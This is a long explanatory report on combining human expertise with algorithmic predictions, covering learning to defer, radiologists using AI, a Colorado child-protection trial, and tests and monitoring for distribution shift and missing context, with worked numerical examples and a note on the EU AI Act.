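Few cases are identical in data such as X-rays. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group cases that look the same to every model in a chosen class. Within such a group S, no model's predictions f(X) have more than a slight association with the outcome:

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

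where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together, and α is a small number. Within each group, the method then fits a simple regression that predicts the outcome from the person's judgment. If the judgment adds nothing in that group, the regression gives it a weight of zero.

In the thermometer example, at the clinic where a tenth of people had exercised, a model that uses only temperature must give everyone with a high reading the same 84% risk. Suppose a nurse can see who is out of breath and judges only the people at rest to be sick. Among people with high readings, the regression then predicts 90% when the nurse says "sick" and 56% otherwise, which reduces squared error in this group by 0.016. The paper guarantees a reduction of at least four times the squared covariance between the nurse's judgment and the outcome, minus 2α. If α is zero, this lower bound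 is 0.009.

On average, people were no more accurate than the algorithms at finding collapsed lungs on X-rays. But Alur and colleagues could identify in advance a group of nearly 30% of patients for whom human judgment improved the prediction. The people may have had information that wasn't in the image, or they may have noticed something in the image that the models in the chosen class could not learn to use.

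### Learning to defer

Another design gives each case either to the model or to a person. In learning to defer, which David Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, a developer trains the model and the rule for handing over cases together. One version of the objective is to minimise

E[(1 − r(x)) × ℓ(h(x), y) + r(x) × (ℓ(m, y) + c)].

Here h(x) is the model's prediction, m is the person's judgment, and ℓ measures the error. The rule r(x) is 1 if the system hands the case to the person and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the cost of the person's time. The best rule hands over a case when the person's expected error plus c is lower than the model's expected error.

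Suppose half of a clinic's patients are routine and half are complicated, and ignore the cost of the nurse's time.

| | Errors, routine patients | Errors, complicated patients | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Nurse alone | 15% | 20% | 17.5% |
| Nurse takes complicated patients | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Same, with the model retrained for routine patients | 8% | 20% | 14% |
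| Same, after a less experienced nurse takes over | 8% | 40% | 24% |

The fourth row shows the advantage of training the two parts together: a simple model can make fewer mistakes with routine patients when it no longer has to fit complicated ones. The danger, shown in the last row, is that the system keeps handing over complicated patients because it learned from the first nurse's judgments, and it now does worse than the original model alone. The retrained model may also have become too inaccurate with complicated patients to take them back.

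The same can happen if the nurse stays but loses access to information, for example because the clinic stops asking patients about their history. Staff changes are also common. Five people held the three advising posts during the Georgia State trial.

People can also change their behaviour temporarily. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and soon returned to normal afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed. A system trained on decisions from the weeks before an election would give a misleading picture of how those judges usually decide.

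Learning to defer also does little for the broken-leg case. The system chooses whether to defer from x, which does not include the leg. It can learn that a person tends to do better with certain kinds of cases, but it cannot identify the particular case where the person knows something decisive. To find such cases, someone has to look at the ones the model would otherwise keep.

### Radiologists with clinical history and AI predictions

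Letting a person see every case along with the model's prediction avoids this limitation, but the person then has to combine the two. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues tested this with professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The radiologists assessed chest X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with the patient's clinical history, with a prediction from an AI that could not use the history, or with both.

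The clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments on average. The AI predictions did not, although the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions improved the assessments when the AI was confident but made them worse when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists made two mistakes when combining the AI's opinion with their own. They gave the AI's opinion too little weight, and they treated the two opinions as independent, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose the odds of a disease are even before anyone looks, and a shadow on the X-ray raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the radiologist and the AI both notice the shadow, the probability is still 80%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice gets odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists could avoid such mistakes, it would usually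 be better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to a radiologist with AI help.

In theory, the prediction would not have helped the radiologists if they had used the image perfectly. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) shows that an ideal decision-maker who already has all of a model's inputs gains nothing from its prediction, since the prediction is calculated from those inputs. Real people miss things, so a prediction can still help them. The clinical history could help even an ideal decision-maker, because it adds information that isn't in the image.

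A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better in tasks where people alone were more accurate than the AI.

### The child protection trial

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) report a more encouraging result from a Colorado county. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, a team of about five social workers discusses the report and decides whether to send an investigator. In the trial, a computer gave some teams a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. The score relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation, which the workers heard before they saw the score.

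The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months and made the score available for a random selection of households. Workers did not have to consult it, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. Grimon and Mills then compared the children's later hospital visits.

| Outcome | Change when workers could see the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index of harm | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
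| Admissions with an injury | −21% | 0.068 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | −44% | 0.063 |
| Urgent admissions | −13% | 0.112 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | −12% | 0.335 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | −60% | 0.004 |

The evidence is promising but not conclusive. All six measures in the index improved, including two rarer ones that the table omits, but no single improvement was significant at the 5% level. Grimon and Mills chose the six measures before the trial, but not the way of combining them or the focus on the worst 1%. A simple count of hospital visits involving any of the six gave a p-value of 0.100.

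Surprisingly, the workers did not investigate more families, or more of the families with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. When teams had the score, investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it. The children whom teams with the score decided not to investigate also suffered less harm later, though this difference was not quite significant at the 5% level.

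Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by saving workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could pay more attention to what the new allegation meant in light of it. With the score available, workers wrote more often in their notes about who was in the household and how the family's situation had changed. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those in which workers expressed uncertainty in their notes.

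The trial could not test the algorithm on its own, because the law requires some investigations regardless of a family's history. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Where they could not know the result, they made assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Workers with the score still did better under plausible assumptions about the effects of an investigation, but the difference in harm was not statistically significant, so this evidence doesn't fully support the paper's claim that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation. There was clearer evidence that relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated without the score.

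### Should the model receive everything?

The workers could see the allegation, but the score didn't take it into account, partly because the text of new reports never reached the state servers that calculated the score. Grimon and Mills also describe the narrow set of inputs as a deliberate choice by the agency. They suggest that this choice reminded workers to use their own expertise, and that knowing what the score left out helped workers decide how much to rely on it.

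The case for giving the model everything is that more information can only improve the best achievable prediction. Unlike a broken leg, an allegation comes with every report, so a model could learn from thousands of past examples. It would also weigh each kind of allegation the same way every time, which people find difficult.

The best design depends on the mistakes people make. Suppose 10% of reported children are at serious risk, which is odds of 1 to 9. A family's history triples the odds, and the new allegation quadruples them. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the correct odds are 12 to 9, or a probability of 57%.

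| Information in the score | What the worker does | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| History only (25%) | Weighs the allegation correctly | 57% |
| History only (25%) | Gives the allegation half its proper weight, doubling the odds | 40% |
| History and allegation (57%) | Accepts the score | 57% |
| History and allegation (57%) | Counts the allegation again | 84% |

Keeping the allegation out of the score prevents the last mistake but allows the second. The Colorado trial cannot show which is more common, because no team received a score that included the allegation. To find out, another trial would have to randomly assign families to a narrow score, a full score or no score. Even with a full score, someone would have to check it against the legal rules and notice unrecorded facts.

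One compromise is to give people a list of the facts that the model did not use. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to produce such a list from a text. For example, it might read a radiologist's report and pick out findings that would improve on the prediction of a model that received only the X-ray. In training, the language model earns a higher reward if its list would improve the best possible decision, so repeating evidence already reflected in the prediction earns little. The paper reports that the lists improved decisions by both people and language models. But the method can find only facts that someone has written down.

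### When human and AI errors are correlated

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure what one source of information adds to another as

R(D and V) − R(D).

D is the decisions already made, V is the new information, and R is the best average payoff achievable with the information in brackets. At the sports centre in the thermometer example, a doctor who knew only the temperature and a nurse who knew only who had exercised would each score 0 points, because neither would treat anyone. Together they would score 400 points per 1,000 people. Testing each person alone would therefore miss the value of combining what they know.

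This measure assumes that someone knows how both sources relate to the truth, but with a new model or task, a person often doesn't know how accurate the AI is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies when a person in that position can use the AI's forecast in a way that is guaranteed to help.

Their basic model assumes normally distributed errors. The person must believe that the AI's forecast has a covariance of at least δ with the truth, where δ is above zero. If the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's, giving the AI's forecast a small weight is then certain to reduce the average squared error. If the errors are positively correlated, with a covariance of up to γ, there is a guarantee only when

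γ < δ × (1 − R²),

where R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the person's own forecast explains. (Byun and Wilder write the last term as a ratio of variances, which is equal to 1 − R² under their assumptions.)

Suppose δ is 0.5. If the person's forecast explains 60% of the variation, the AI is sure to help only if γ is below 0.2. If it explains 90%, γ must be below 0.05. So an expert has good reason to be wary of an unfamiliar AI that tends to make the same mistakes. Byun and Wilder point out that the case for using the AI then rests largely on the person's weakness, which makes it closer to a case for automation.

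Giving people and models different information can make their errors negatively correlated. Suppose a child's risk is the sum of points for family history, which only the model sees, and points for the new allegation, which only the worker sees. Among children with the same total, those with the most points for history must have the fewest for the allegation, so the model's forecast is highest where the worker's is lowest, and their errors tend to cancel out. This may be one advantage of the Colorado design, but Grimon and Mills did not measure the correlation, and the workers could also look up the family's history.

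Language models may be less suited to this role by default. Byun and Wilder compared the models' forecasts with people's on real-world events and social science questions, and found that the two sets of errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

Positive correlation doesn't rule out a benefit. If the person knows from past cases how their own forecasts and the AI's relate to the truth, they can work out how much weight to give the AI, so it can help whenever it adds any information. An organisation could build a record of such cases by asking staff for their own judgment before they see the model's, and keeping both until the outcome is known. It would need to start a new record when the model or the staff changed.

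## Testing for missing context and monitoring for it

As the thermometer example showed, an overall score on randomly chosen test cases will not reveal missing context. Developers can design more revealing tests before release, but they also have to keep checking afterwards because the context can change.

### Holding out whole sites and later periods

Developers can improve testing by holding back whole groups of cases instead of random rows. Suppose a developer has records from five hospitals and trains a model on the 2021 to 2023 records from hospitals A to D.

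| Test cases | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Random rows from A to D, 2021–2023 | Performance on more patients from the same places and years |
| Hospital E, 2021–2023 | Performance at a new hospital |
| Hospitals A to D, 2024 | Performance a year later at the same hospitals |
| Hospital E, 2024 | Performance at a new hospital a year later |

The developer can then repeat the exercise with each of the other hospitals as E. Reporting every result is important because an average can hide a failure. If the AUC is 0.80 at four hospitals and 0.60 at the fifth, the average is still 0.76. All of a patient's records should stay on the same side of the split, and a test on later periods has to allow for late outcomes. If an outcome takes 30 days to appear, a model trained on 1 January could not have learned from patients admitted in late December.

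The developer also has to decide which groups to hold out. Groh suggests asking what the task is, who it is for, when, where and why it happens, how people measure it, and whether any intervention might alter the features or labels. For example, if a new hospital might use scanners from a different manufacturer, the developer could hold out all the images from one manufacturer's scanners.

A lower score on held-out data does not prove that a particular variable is missing. Groh describes how researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, by closely following the original procedures. Existing models' accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on the new test sets, and neither chance nor any obvious change in the images seemed to explain the drop.

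### Calibration within each context

A model can be perfectly calibrated overall yet miscalibrated in every context. Suppose a model predicts which emergency patients will need intensive care, and a developer checks it on 500 patients from a city hospital and 500 from a rural one.

| Predicted risk | City: patients | City: actual rate | Rural: patients | Rural: actual rate | Actual rate overall |
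|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 10% | 400 | 30% | 20% |
| 60% | 100 | 50% | 100 | 70% | 60% |

The last column matches the first exactly, but every prediction is 10 points too high in the city and 10 points too low in rural areas. If doctors transfer patients whose predicted risk exceeds 25%, they will not transfer 400 rural patients whose actual risk is 30%.

This check requires the context of each test case, even if the model will never receive it as an input. Asking 200 test patients whether they have just exercised takes much less work than adding the question to years of training records. But results from small groups are unreliable. Among 20 patients with a true risk of 20%, one to seven could easily have the outcome, so a developer who checks dozens of small groups will find some that look miscalibrated by chance, a problem that partial pooling helps with too.

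Developers can compare error rates in the same way. Groh cites an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial systems that classified people's gender from photographs. The error rate was under 1% for men with light skin but as high as 35% for women with dark skin. The most widely used benchmarks contained mostly people with light skin, so a high overall score on them was little evidence that a system was accurate for anyone else.

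### Removing or swapping the context

A developer who has given a model some context should check whether the model uses it. One test is to retrain the model without the context and compare the errors. A quicker test is to shuffle the context column among the test cases and rerun the same model. In the thermometer data, where a tenth of the people had exercised, retraining without the exercise column raises the squared error by 0.009, while shuffling the column raises it by 0.015. Shuffling raises the error more because the model still uses the column, which is now wrong for some people. Retraining is therefore the way to measure how much the context improves predictions, since shuffling measures only how much the existing model relies on it.

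A developer can also test a model by changing the context of a single case. If someone has a high reading, switching "at rest" to "exercised" should lower the predicted risk from 90% to 56%. If the prediction doesn't change, the model isn't using that column. Some swaps produce impossible cases, such as a pregnant man, and the model's predictions for those mean little.

These tests can mislead if all the data come from one setting. The column for English proficiency added almost nothing in California but 8 points in Puerto Rico, so it is best to run the removal test on held-out sites as well. Removing a column may also have no effect because other inputs contain the same information, as X-ray images contained information about the hospital.

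### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the model makes predictions about real cases as they arrive, but the staff who make decisions don't see the predictions. The developer later compares them with what the staff did and what happened.

A developer can run a model on live data without anyone acting on its predictions, so the predictions cannot influence the outcomes. This test can expose problems that old records hide. For example, a laboratory result may be in every old record but reach the live system hours after the model needs it. The developer can also compare the time of each warning with the time staff acted, since the timing of warnings was the weak point of Epic's first sepsis model.

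Silent trials can take a long time. If a hospital sees 50 suitable patients a day and 2% have the outcome, collecting 100 such cases will take over three months. Outcomes in a silent trial still reflect current treatment, so one would not have corrected the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma. Finding out how people will respond to the predictions requires a trial in which some staff see them, like the one in Colorado.

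### Why alarms on inputs mislead

Once a model is in use, the outcomes it predicts may not be known for weeks or years, so many organisations monitor the inputs instead. Software compares recent inputs with older ones and raises an alarm if they differ. Examples from earlier sections show why this is a poor guide to whether the model still works.

| What changes | Alarm on the inputs | The model's predictions |
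|---|---|---|
| A clinic gets more high temperature readings, each meaning what it did before | Sounds | Still right |
| A shipping company starts replacing compressors late instead of early | Silent | Wrong for 80% of compressors |
| More patients arrive straight from exercise | Sounds | Too high after a high reading |

A more sensitive alarm would go off more often in the first situation and still miss the second, because the sensor readings in the second have not changed.

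Large volumes of data make false alarms worse. Suppose a website has a million visits a week and the share from mobile phones rises from 50% to 50.3%. A standard statistical test would flag this change, because a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1 time in 45,000, but it is too small to matter to most models. If the software also tests 200 unrelated features daily at the 1% level, it will raise about two false alarms a day even when nothing has changed.

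*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes an online shop where visits from younger users suddenly drop. The drop could have any of three causes, and the alarm would be the same for each. If the shop has run an advertising campaign aimed at older people, the engineers can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, the model needs retraining. If a software change has corrupted the data, someone has to repair the data.

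### Monitoring with knowledge of the system

Leest and colleagues propose that engineers interpret alarms using information about the system around the model. They define context as anything beyond the model's features, predictions and outcomes, including public holidays, competitors' plans, failed software jobs and notes about database changes. Organisations already have much of this information, but it is scattered across chat messages and the memories of individual engineers.

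A review of 94 studies published between 2009 and 2024 sorts contextual information by the part of the system it concerns, the kind of fact it is, and how people record it. For example, the rule that nobody can be active for more than 168 hours a week is an expected property of the outside world, written as a logical statement. Some monitoring systems also use facts deliberately withheld from the model, such as a person's race, to check whether it makes more errors for some groups than for others.

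An invented example shows how an investigation might go. A shop uses a model to predict which customers are about to leave, and sends them discounts. One week, the number of discounts rises by 22%.

1. The engineers find that recorded customer activity has fallen, which would make the model predict more departures.
2. They look for outside causes. The customers' ages haven't changed, there was no holiday, and activity fell equally in every group, which makes a competitor's campaign aimed at young people unlikely.
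3. They trace the activity figures back to a table of visits and find a message about a software update. The update left an old field for the length of a visit empty in about 35% of records, and the system was discarding those records.
4. They rerun the model on data from before the update, and the number of discounts returns to normal.

The last step provides the strongest evidence. Without it, the engineers would have only a plausible story and a coincidence in time.

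The evidence for this approach comes from practitioners' reports and from how often researchers have used each kind of information. For instance, the review found 13 studies that define subgroups with logical rules and 10 that track outside conditions such as the weather. Those counts only measure popularity, and Leest and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested how effective the patterns are. They also accept that maintaining so much information takes substantial resources and that simple rules of thumb may sometimes be enough.

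A follow-up paper, *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), outlines how software could help find the cause of a shift in the data. Engineers would draw a map of what causes what, from the outside world through the data pipeline to the final decision. The software would then find the part of the system where the shift began, look for a faulty component there, and check for an outside cause if it found none.

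To attribute a change, it replaces one link in the map at a time with its newer version. Suppose half of a shop's users were under 25 last month, and 80% of them were active, compared with 40% of older users, so 60% were active overall. This month only 30% are under 25, which by itself would lower the figure to 52%. If the actual figure is 45%, the change in ages explains 8 points of the fall and something else explains the other 7. When the order of the replacements affects the answer, one suitable method is to average over all orders, which gives Shapley values.

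The map can point only to causes that someone has included in it. If a competitor's sale is missing, the software will report that activity changed for no known reason, and people will have to investigate. The proposal is an outline with a research agenda, and it contains no test of whether the maps lead engineers to the right cause.

### Dividing a fall in performance

Tracing a change in the data does not show how much it harms the model. With outcomes from both the old and the new setting, an analyst can divide a rise in error between changed inputs and changed outcomes for the same inputs. Write L(x) for the average loss on cases with inputs x. The rise is then

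Σ_x [P_new(x) − P_old(x)] L_old(x) + Σ_x P_new(x) [L_new(x) − L_old(x)].

The first sum changes how common each input is and keeps the old losses. The second keeps the new inputs and changes the losses.

When the thermometer model moved to the sports centre, its squared error rose from 0.112 to 0.215. The formula attributes 0.009 of the rise to changed inputs and 0.094 to changed outcomes, but this split depends on the order in which the two changes are considered.

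| Method | Changed inputs | Changed outcomes for the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Change the inputs first | 0.009 | 0.094 |
| Change the outcomes first | 0.039 | 0.064 |
| Compare outcomes on inputs common to both settings | 0.022 | 0.081 |

The last row follows *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, the source of the technique behind the WhyShift results. The technique gives most weight to inputs that are common in both settings, because an analyst cannot compare outcomes for inputs that occur in only one.

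The division also depends on which variables the analyst has. If the records included exercise, the whole rise of 0.103 would count as a change in inputs. This suggests that an analyst can test a suspected missing variable by adding it to the analysis and checking whether the share due to changed outcomes shrinks.

Estimating L_new(x) requires outcomes from the new setting, but a modest sample can be enough. If doctors checked whether 100 randomly chosen people with high readings at the sports centre were sick, the estimated rate of sickness would typically be within about 5 percentage points of the true 65%, so it would be easy to distinguish from the model's 84%.

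### While the outcomes are late

The sample has to be random, because the outcomes that arrive first often differ from the rest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 loans will end in default. After six months, 25 have defaulted and 100 borrowers have repaid early. The default rate among these settled loans is 20%, four times the true rate of 5%. The lender could compare the loans with older ones at the same age, but the comparison is reliable only if borrowers still default and repay at the same pace.

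Where experts can judge cases before the outcomes are known, the organisation can pay them to judge a small random sample each week. It can also decide in advance how to respond to an alarm that comes before any outcomes do, such as by returning to an older model or asking staff to review the highest-stakes cases.

Another option is to estimate the model's current performance from old cases whose outcomes are known. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that every such estimate depends on an assumption about what has changed. Their main example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity can drop because subscribers are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Software may also cause the same drop by failing to match subscribers to their listening records and filling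 the gaps with zeros, in which case their risk of leaving stays the same.

The researchers simulated both problems and tried two existing methods. Importance weighting assumes the mix of subscribers changed. Optimal transport matches new cases to old ones and reuses the old outcomes, which assumes only the recording changed. The table shows the average error in estimating the model's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of departures the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right.

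| What changed | Assuming performance is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The recording of activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption held. When both things changed, it would have been better to assume that performance had stayed the same.

### Reproducing the fault on old data

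Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both kinds of change on old data:

1. They use the pipeline's logs to find out which steps have changed. The logs might show, for example, that matching failed for half of the subscribers.
2. They apply the same fault to old cases with known outcomes, by deleting the activity of a random half.
3. They reweight the old cases so that variables the fault did not affect, such as age and country, match the current mix.
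4. They run the model on the altered cases and measure its performance.

Rerunning the test with one fault removed and comparing the results gives an estimate of the value of repairing that fault. The test is counterfactual because it estimates how the model would have performed on the old cases under today's conditions.

This table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data. The first column of results is an average across 12 public datasets.

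| Method | 12 datasets | Music subscribers | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy is unchanged | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Importance weighting on all features | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Reproduce only the fault | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Reproduce the fault and the change in population | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The combined method did best in all three columns. The top row also shows how much accuracy changed on average. Compared with that row, ordinary importance weighting removed most of the error for the music service, and reproducing the fault removed about two more points. A simpler method did better on some other measures. For the loan model's F1, assuming no change gave an error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.4 for the combined method.

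The tests used real differences between populations, but the researchers inserted the faults themselves and, in the main tests, specified which steps had changed. When they inserted four faults at once and specified only some of them, the estimates got worse as more faults were left unspecified. Real faults may also be harder to reproduce, and no company has yet reported using the method on its own incidents.

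A 12-week simulation of the music service, in which outcomes arrived after 37 days, shows how the tests could help engineers choose what to repair. The largest change in week 6 was that many subscribers had lost their profile data, but repairing this would barely have helped. A changed list of payment types was doing more harm. In week 9, the method correctly identified an error in currency units as the most valuable problem to fix, although it underestimated the benefit.

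The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The researchers did not establish why. But the method assumes that subscribers who match on the unaffected variables still behave as they did before, so it cannot detect a concept shift among them. To detect one, the music service would have had to wait to see which subscribers left.

### Choosing a response

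If a fault in the data pipeline caused the problem, the first response should be to repair it. Retraining on the faulty data would teach the model that zero activity often means nothing, and its predictions would be wrong again once someone fixed the fault. When the world itself has changed, there are several options. At the sports centre, they would look like this:

| Response | At the sports centre | What it requires |
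|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Give no prediction for people who may have exercised | A way to recognise them, and staff to assess them |
| Restrict use | Use the model only at clinics where most people are at rest | Someone to enforce the rule |
| Recalibrate | Lower the prediction for a high reading from 84% to 65% | About 100 new diagnoses |
| Collect the missing variable | Ask about exercise, and predict 90% or 56% | Past cases that record exercise, or new diagnoses for both groups |
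| Retrain | Learn the relation again from local cases | Many new diagnoses |

Recalibration takes little work because it corrects only the predicted percentages. It cannot give different predictions to people with the same reading, and the correction will fail if the share of exercisers changes again. Collecting the missing variable solves both problems, but only if someone has identified the right one. Retraining suits a model with many inputs whose meanings have changed in different ways. But if staff have been acting on the old model's predictions, the retrained model will learn from outcomes that partly reflect those actions.

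Abstaining and restricting use are the quickest responses because they require no new outcome data. But they pass work to other people, as happened when the eye-screening system in Thailand rejected photographs.

### Stating where a model should work

People can restrict a model to suitable settings only if they know which settings its developers intended it for. Groh recommends stating a model's limitations clearly and points to standard formats for doing so, such as model cards. For the thermometer model, it would be useful to state that the developers tested it at one clinic, where half the people were sick and a tenth had just exercised, and that nobody has tested it where exercise is more common.

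The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit. Under Article 10(4), reproduced in *Article 10 Data and data governance*, data sets must take into account what is particular to the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of intended use, but only as far as the system's intended purpose requires. Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance* adds the Act's definition of that purpose, which covers the context and conditions of use that the provider gives in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The provider's own description of the intended use therefore helps determine what data the provider needs.

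Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122* reproduces a passage saying that authorities should presume a system complies with the relevant data requirement if its provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the intended setting. The passage does not say how closely the data must match the setting or how to test the match.

The duty has not yet taken effect. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. For systems built into products such as medical devices, Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028.
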